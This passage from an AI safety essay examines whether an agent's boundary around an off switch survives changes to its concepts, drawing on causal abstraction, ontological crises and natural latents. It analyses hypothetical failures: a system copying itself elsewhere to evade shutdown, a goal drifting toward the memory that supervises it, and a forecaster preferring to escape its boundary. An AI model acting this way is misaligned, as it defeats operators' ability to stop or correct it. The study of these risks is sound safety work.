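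Work on causal representation learning offers a different sort of guarantee. Its methods try to recover causal variables from raw data such as pixels, and its theorems state when the data would leave only one answer. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı et al., 2025) proves one such result for hidden variables that an unknown but invertible transformation turns into the data. Two interventions on each variable are enough to recover the variables, apart from their order and units, if each intervention cuts the variable off from its usual causes. If the transformation is linear, one such intervention per variable is enough. Researchers do not need to know which variable each intervention changed.

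They do need each intervention to change only one variable, and they have to assume this before they know what the variables are. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this brings back Omar and Sofia's difficulty. For an off switch, the designers would need ways of changing its reliability without changing anything else that the system represents. Unplugging the switch might work, unless the operators also behave differently when it is unplugged.

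Designers may still be able to find the switch despite these results, but they should fix the permitted kind of map before searching and test the map they find on situations they did not use to find it. They should also run the same search on an untrained network. If that search succeeds too, the success comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned. A map that passes these tests gives some reason to think that the trained network has a variable for the switch and uses it in its predictions.

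Even then, the network may represent the switch in more than one place. If it also has a variable for the current in the wire, it can use that to work out whether the switch will stop the system, even after the designers cut the variable they found. The designers can look for such routes by cutting the variable and checking whether the system's choices still depend on how each plan affects the switch. They can check only the plans they think of, and the results hold only until further learning changes the network's concepts.

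## What happens to the specification when the agent's concepts change

When designers cut an arrow in a learned model, they define the cut in terms of the network's current representation of the variables. If the network later represents one of those variables, such as a switch, differently, the cut has to be translated into the new representation, and there may be several ways to do this. Whether the original boundary is preserved depends on whether those translations agree.

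### Two routes to one prediction

An agent that learns usually moves from a coarse model to a more detailed one. An abstraction map, τ, takes each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one, much as a physicist can calculate the temperature of a gas from the motions of its molecules. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, worked out when two such models agree about the effects of interventions. Take an intervention i in the detailed model. We can calculate its results there and translate them with τ. Or we can translate the intervention itself into a coarse intervention, ω(i), and calculate the results in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes always lead to the same probabilities:

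τ(results of i in the detailed model) = results of ω(i) in the coarse model.

The test is whether mapping and intervening commute, meaning that doing them in either order gives the same result. Total cholesterol fails this test because two diets that raise it equally can have opposite effects on the heart.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe a vote in which 99 people decide on a proposal and the campaign for it can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model records only each group's total and which side wins. Whichever advertisements the campaign runs, adding up the individual votes gives the same probabilities as the coarse model. But if someone could also make voter 3 vote yes, it is unclear which intervention in the coarse model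 would correspond to that. Whether the two models are consistent therefore depends on which interventions the modellers allow. Rubenstein and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, in which the models would no longer match if they allowed more interventions.

An agent with a boundary holds one variable at a value while it tries out different actions. The translation must therefore also preserve the way interventions build on each other, as Rubenstein and colleagues require. Suppose a coarse variable S is the sum of A and B, where A is normally 1 and B varies. Setting B to 0 makes S equal to 1, so it seems to hold S at 1. Setting A to 0 as well makes S equal to 0. The detailed model allows both interventions together, but in the coarse model S can't be set to 0 while it is held at 1. An agent that treated holding B fixed as holding S fixed would be right only as long as none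 of its actions changed A.

### When a boundary survives

Suppose the agent's old model had it hold a variable Y at the value y. Let h be any way of holding fixed the new variables that correspond to Y, at values that give Y = y. The boundary survives the change of model if, for every action x and every h,

τ(results of x with h, in the new model) = results of x with Y held at y, in the old model.

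Every way of holding the corresponding new variables fixed has the same effect on the old ones. An agent whose objective depends only on the old variables therefore ranks its actions as it did before, whichever h it uses.

This leaves open what counts as holding Y fixed. Beckers and Halpern object that Rubenstein and colleagues let modellers choose the translation of interventions separately from the translation of states, which can hide important differences. Their own rule derives the translation of interventions from the translation of states. Setting some new variables then counts as setting Y to y only if the states that remain possible map onto exactly the states in which Y is y.

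Beckers and Halpern also want the match to hold whatever the probabilities of different circumstances. Otherwise two unrelated models can count as transformations of each other if each has one circumstance that is certain to occur and nobody intervenes. A boundary that survived only in this weak sense might fail as soon as the agent met an unusual situation. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also treats exact transformations as arguably too flexible and adopts their stricter notion. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) uses a different framework, which requires from the start that the match hold independently of the probabilities.

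Boundaries are easiest to maintain when each old variable has its own separate group of new ones, as each total in the voting example has its own 33 voters. A designer can then hold the whole group fixed. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under some technical conditions, such groups always exist when every intervention in the coarse model has a counterpart in the detailed one. But *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that have these counterparts without the separate groups. A designer could therefore find no group of new variables that corresponds to the switch, even though holding the switch fixed still makes sense.

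### A forecaster whose event was two things

The forecaster of bank runs has so far treated "the event" as a single thing with probability q = 0.1 + 0.6p, where p is its announcement. Suppose it now learns that there were two things. The bank may really suffer a run, which has probability

e = 0.1 + 0.4p.

The official record, which determines the forecaster's penalty, may also show a run when there was none, because clerks who have read an alarming forecast log some ordinary bad days as runs. The record therefore shows a run with probability

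r = e + 0.2p.

Since r = 0.1 + 0.6p, the old model predicted the record perfectly, and the forecaster's past scores don't show that it was wrong. But the instruction to hold the event fixed could now mean holding fixed e, the recording shift of 0.2p, or both.

With r in place of q, the expected penalty simplifies to r(1−2p) + p². If the forecaster holds both responses fixed, r stays the same when the forecaster considers other announcements, so it announces 0.25, as it did when it held q fixed. At that announcement, e is 0.2 and the recording shift is 0.05.

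Now suppose it holds only the event fixed, at some value e*, and counts its influence on the clerks. Then r = e* + 0.2p, and the penalty is

e* + (0.2 − 2e*)p + 0.6p².

This is lowest at p = (e* − 0.1)/0.6. The held value, e*, has to equal the value that results, 0.1 + 0.4p. Substituting this for e* gives p = 2p/3, which is true only when p = 0. A forecaster that starts at 0.25 and corrects e* after each round next announces 0.167, then 0.111, and so on, approaching 0.

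If the forecaster instead holds only the recording shift fixed, at s*, then r = 0.1 + 0.4p + s*. The slope of the penalty is 0.2 − 2s* + 0.4p. Since s* has to equal 0.2p, the last two terms cancel, and the slope is 0.2 at every announcement. A lower announcement always looks better, so the forecaster again ends at 0.

| Held fixed | Response still counted | Slope of the penalty | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
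| Event and recording shift | none | 0.8p − 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Event only | 0.2p | 0.4p | 0 |
| Recording shift only | 0.4p | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.6p | 0.4 − 0.4p | 0 |

Holding either half fixed on its own gives the same announcement as having no boundary. More generally, if the forecaster still counts a response of kp, the slope is (k − 0.2) + (0.8 − 2k)p. With k = 0.15 the forecaster announces 0.10, although the record then shows a run 16 per cent of the time. Once k reaches 0.2, a third of the whole response, the forecaster announces 0, so a boundary that covers two thirds of an influence can be as useless as one that covers none.

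Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, if the old q corresponds to r, holding e alone fixed does not hold q fixed, because r can still vary. The designers must hold fixed either both responses or r itself. The rule therefore gives them the same answer as before, but only because they matched q to the record. If by "the event" they meant a real run, the announcement of 0.25 is too high, because runs happen only 20 per cent of the time. They would then have to score the forecaster on e as well as hold e fixed, and it would announce one sixth, where the announcement equals the probability of a run. Under the old model, they had no reason to decide whether they meant the record or a real run.

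### Merging, bypassing and vanishing

The forecaster's boundary failed because the held variable split. A change in concepts can also merge a held variable with one the agent optimises, add a route around it, or leave it with no counterpart in the new model.

Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and a coarse model that records only how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. Suppose an agent holds the upper count fixed and tries to raise the left one. Once it learns about pixels, it finds that the two halves share the upper left quarter. If no pixel in the upper half is black, at most 2,500 of the left half's 5,000 pixels can be black. The agent can raise the left count without changing the upper one by blackening pixels only in the lower left quarter, or by blackening one in the upper left and whitening one in the upper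 right. Someone then has to decide whether offsetting changes like these count as leaving the upper half alone.

The overlap can also be complete. Suppose a system holds fixed how readily its operators would stop it and tries to make them more satisfied with its work. It then learns that both depend entirely on the operators' trust. If it holds trust fixed, it has no reason to do good work. If it optimises trust, it changes how readily they would stop it, which it was supposed to hold fixed.

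In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the coarse model contains an object's kinetic and potential energy, and the detailed model contains its speed, height and mass. An object of 1 kg that moves at 1 metre per second, 1 metre above the ground, has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and 9.81 joules of potential energy. Doubling its mass doubles both. But their rule translates setting the mass into leaving the coarse model unchanged, so the two models give different energies. Beckers and Halpern restore the match by disallowing interventions on mass alone. That is reasonable for a modeller who never changes the mass, but designers can't rule out an intervention that their system can carry out.

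An agent can learn a way around a held variable without changing the variable. Suppose the system that values finishing its task at 10 holds its chance of being stopped at 30 per cent, so that leaving everything alone is worth 7. The system then learns that it can run a copy of itself on another machine, which will finish the task even if someone presses the switch. That plan is worth 9, after subtracting 1 for running the copy. It doesn't affect the switch, so the boundary doesn't count against it. The designers chose the switch as the variable to hold fixed because pressing it stopped the work, and in the system's old model the work couldn't continue after that.

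A commenter under *Partial Agency* described how a system's goal could change as it learns new concepts. Suppose training has produced a question-answering system with the intended goal. Its model of the world contains a concept for accurate answers, which it marks as what it wants. The system later learns about its own workings, including a memory location that stores the answer used to supervise it, and forms a second concept for whatever that location contains. Because it looks for patterns, it notices that the two concepts always have the same value and links them. The mark might then spread to the second concept, or move to it entirely, so that the system wants certain bits in memory instead of accurate answers.

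Wei Dai's earlier objection concerned a network that acquired such a goal during training. In the commenter's story, the system starts with the right goal and loses it after training ends, without further feedback. The commenter thought this at least possible, depending on how the system works. While the system knows only about questions and answers, it can improve the match only by giving better answers. Once it learns about the memory location, it has another way to improve the match, which nobody blocked because the system's old model did not include that location.

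In the remaining and most complete failure, the agent's new concepts leave out what the specification refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that understands only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms there move. If the agent replaces its physics with quantum mechanics, its new ontology may not refer to atoms at all, so a goal stated in terms of their movement no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. A boundary around the position of certain atoms in a switch would lose its meaning in the same way.

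### Translating a goal from one ontology to another

De Blanc proposes to resolve such a crisis with a map φ from the states of the new ontology to those of the old. If U is the agent's utility function on the old states, the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). The map may also spread a new state over several old ones, in which case the agent averages their utilities.

To find the map, de Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent can take a fixed set of actions and receive a fixed set of sensor readings. A good pair of maps, one in each direction, lets either model replace the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings. De Blanc's program adjusts both maps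 step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map matched the ends of the corridor to each other and the places next to the ends to their old counterparts. It mapped the new middle place to each of the two old inner places with a probability of about one half. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other place got 0, which is what most people would expect.

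De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large ontologies. It also translates states and utilities, whereas a boundary concerns which influences the agent counts. An agent can sensibly average utilities, valuing the middle place at half of what it valued an old inner place, but averaging makes less sense for a boundary. If the forecaster leaves out half of its influence on r, it still counts a response of 0.3p, which is more than enough to make it announce 0.

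The method also seems to put the record ahead of the real event, because the forecaster's sensors detect only the record. A state in which the record shows a run but none occurred produces the same reading as the old state "run", so the method pairs the two. This happens to preserve the announcement of 0.25, but it also defines "the event" by what the agent can observe, which may not be what its designers cared about. De Blanc himself rejects goals stated solely in terms of an agent's sensor readings, because a reading is only a proxy for the changes in the world that people want.

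### Noticing that translations disagree

Another approach is to detect when no single translation is clearly best. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for changes of model that leave an old concept or goal underdefined. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each red object it sorts into a bin, and every red object it has met is a smooth cube. When it meets a red cube covered in fur, it could count red objects or smooth ones. Both rules fit its whole history, but the furry cube counts only under the first. Armstrong proposes that at such points the robot should act more cautiously or ask people what they want.

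A more detailed model doesn't always have this effect. If the robot learns to tell scarlet from crimson, but both shades occur only on smooth cubes, the possible translations still agree about every object it meets.

The approach suits the split forecaster well. Before announcing anything, the forecaster could work out the answer under each translation of "hold the event fixed". The answers are 0.25, 0 and 0, so it would know that it had to ask, even without knowing which translation was right. But it could compare only the translations it had thought of. The system that discovered it could copy itself might find that every translation of "the switch" gives the same answer, since its switch has not become ambiguous.

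A series of small changes to the robot's model can also hide an ambiguity in its goal. In training, colour and shape always went together, so a reward for red objects could equally have been a reward for cubes. Suppose the robot's first new model describes a world with objects of every shape but records only their colour. The obvious translation of the goal is to count red objects, and it stays the same when a later model adds shape. Neither step looks ambiguous, but a robot that went straight from its training to the final model would see that the reward might have been for cubes. The robot therefore has to compare each new model with the one in which people first specified the goal.

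Rubenstein and colleagues prove that if a second model is an exact transformation of a first, and a third of the second, then the third is an exact transformation of the first. A chain of exact transformations therefore introduces no error. Real transformations will usually be approximate, however, and their errors can accumulate.

### Concepts that have to reappear

It would be better to choose held variables that any later model must contain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when this is possible. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

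For the guarantee to hold, her variable has to mediate between X₁ and X₂, which means that the two are independent once we know its value. It also has to be redundant, which means that we can work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. For example, we can estimate the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any sizeable part of it, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant parts are nearly independent.

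Suppose a camera and a power log in another building both reveal the position of an off switch. The camera also picks up the weather, and the log picks up small changes in voltage, but the switch's position is the only information they share. That position is then a natural latent. Bob may use any hidden variables that fully explain why the camera and the log agree. His variables must carry all the information the two share, including the switch's position, so they determine that position.

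Redundancy is also necessary. Without it, Bob could use the camera's picture as his hidden variable, since once we know the picture, we can learn nothing more about the log from it. But his variable would not determine the switch's position if the picture didn't show it. The same applies if he uses the log.

The theorem tolerates small errors in both properties. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol knows nothing about a coin's bias, so she treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The two majorities nearly always agree, so the majority in one batch is almost redundant. After seeing one batch, Carol is uncertain about the majority in the other by only 0.058 bits on average, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. By the theorem, the coin's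 bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

In practice it is easier to find variables that meet a weaker version of redundancy. Once we know one observable, the other must add no information about the variable, but neither has to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell had announced a proof that whenever such a variable exists, so does a natural latent in the stricter sense, but the proof contained a fatal flaw. In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) has now proved the claim with the help of language models, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. If the weaker conditions hold with a small total error, some variable meets the stricter ones with at most a constant times that error. The constant was 1,771, and others soon reduced it to 96, so an error of 0.001 bits under the weaker conditions guarantees one of at most 0.096 bits under the stricter ones.

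*Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests applying these results to neural networks. If some of a network's activations mediate between two sets of observations and can be estimated from either set alone, those activations carry approximately the same information as any other natural latent for those observations. Designers could use these conditions to look for the switch again after the network has learned more. *A Summary of Condensation* describes a related theory that also gives conditions under which two agents will or won't use the same hidden variables.

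When an agent's concepts change, the condition most likely to fail is that both models make the same predictions, since an agent often adopts a new model because it predicts better. The theorem helps by allowing Alice and Bob to disagree about everything except X₁ and X₂, but the discussion of *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the results are not always robust if they agree only approximately about these two. One version of the theory partly avoids this problem. A participant in the discussion added that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't come close to determining. The position of a switch is a good candidate for a natural latent, much better than whether the operators are freely deciding to leave it alone.

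### Keeping the variable without keeping the cut

Even when a held variable reappears, the agent may be unable to hold it fixed. If Bob's hidden variable is the camera's whole picture, it determines the switch's position, but his model has no separate variable for that position. To hold the position fixed, he would have to say what happens to the rest of the picture. The guarantee is stronger if Bob's variable is also a natural latent, because Bob's variable and the held variable then determine each other.

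Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't establish the direction of causal arrows, because they concern a single probability distribution and don't cover interventions. Omar's two models, one in which A causes B and one in which B causes A, contain the same variables with the same probabilities, so no theorem of this kind could distinguish them. A designer who wants to cut the arrow from A to B needs to know which model is right.

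An arrow can disappear even under an exact transformation, which takes account of interventions. Beckers and Halpern construct two models with variables X₁ and X₂, each of which is 0 or 1. In the first model, X₂ copies X₁, and the only interventions set X₁. In the second, neither variable affects the other, and the only interventions set both to the same value. If we translate "set X₁ to 1" as "set both to 1", and likewise for 0, each model is an exact transformation of the other, and every state keeps its meaning. Suppose X₁ is a system's plan and X₂ is the state of its switch. A system that moved from the first model to the second would find no arrow from its plan to the switch, so it would have nothing to cut. The plan would still influence the switch, but the system would now treat that influence as part of the action of setting both.

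*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains a similar case, in which an exact transformation holds although a causal relationship is lost in the coarser model. Beckers and Halpern's rule excludes their own example because every state translates to itself, so setting X₁ has to translate to setting X₁, and the two models then give different results for X₂. To preserve a cut, designers therefore need a rule that ties the translation of interventions to the translation of variables.

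*On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies methods that learn a hidden causal model from pairs of observations, one before and one after a random, unknown intervention. An earlier result required interventions on each hidden variable individually, which is impossible in many systems. The paper instead considers interventions on arbitrary groups of variables. Such data is closer to what a designer could get for a switch, since unplugging it may change several things at once.

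Whether a cut still works after the agent's concepts change also depends on how the designers made it. If the system evaluates every plan with the switch in the state it would have under some baseline, a newly discovered route into the switch makes no difference, because the system ignores everything that would change the switch. If the designers cut only one arrow, the new route is open. Neither method closes a route that avoids the switch, such as running a copy on another machine.

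### Whether the agent has a reason to free itself

An agent may be able to influence how its boundary carries over. Suppose the forecaster can choose between a translation that keeps its boundary, which leads it to announce 0.25, and one that does not, which leads it to announce 0. Its preference depends on what it holds fixed while choosing. If it holds a response fixed, it uses the value that response has under its present announcement of 0.25.

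| Held fixed while choosing a translation | Expected penalty with the boundary | Expected penalty if freed | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1875 | 0.10 | free itself |
| Event and recording shift | 0.1875 | 0.25 | keep the boundary |
| Recording shift only | 0.1875 | 0.15 | free itself |
| Event only | 0.1875 | 0.20 | keep the boundary |

If the boundary covers the choice of translation as well as the choice of announcement, the forecaster sees no gain in escaping it, because announcing 0 looks like a mistake when the record will show a run 25 per cent of the time. If the boundary covers only announcements, the forecaster counts the real effect of its choice and prefers to escape. In the last row, it would reject a sudden move to 0 but accept a smaller one. Announcing 0.167 has an expected penalty of about 0.183, slightly less than 0.1875, and a series of such steps leads to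 0.

People often argue that an agent has a reason to preserve its goal, because a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. This argument supports keeping a boundary only if the boundary is part of how the agent judges its future self. A stop-gradient around one quantity in one calculation may not be part of that judgment. For example, the forecaster's goal is a low penalty, and a future self without the boundary would achieve a lower penalty.

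*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) considers agents whose goals developers may later want to change. It calls a goal corrigible if the best actions are always the same as they would be if updates through designated channels were guaranteed to leave the goal in place. An agent with such a goal has no reason to resist an update or to provoke one. If designers supplied each new translation of the boundary through such a channel, the agent would have no reason to steer them towards a translation that frees it. But the definition covers updates that arrive through the channel, so it doesn't obviously cover a change of meaning that happens inside the agent as it learns.

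Designers could also take the choice away from the agent. De Blanc suggests that programmers might specify a family of ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before they turn the agent on. The agent would then never face a crisis in which it could favour one translation. This works only if the family includes every ontology the agent will adopt, which is hard to ensure for a network that forms its own concepts.

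An agent can also lose a boundary that it has no reason to remove. In the commenter's story about the memory location, the system's goal changes because of how it stores associations, and it never compares the old goal with the new one. Further training could then favour the change, because a forecaster whose concepts have drifted until the boundary no longer covers its influence has a lower expected penalty than one whose boundary is intact. An outer process that copies the best-scoring learners, like the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested, would tend to keep the forecaster that had drifted.
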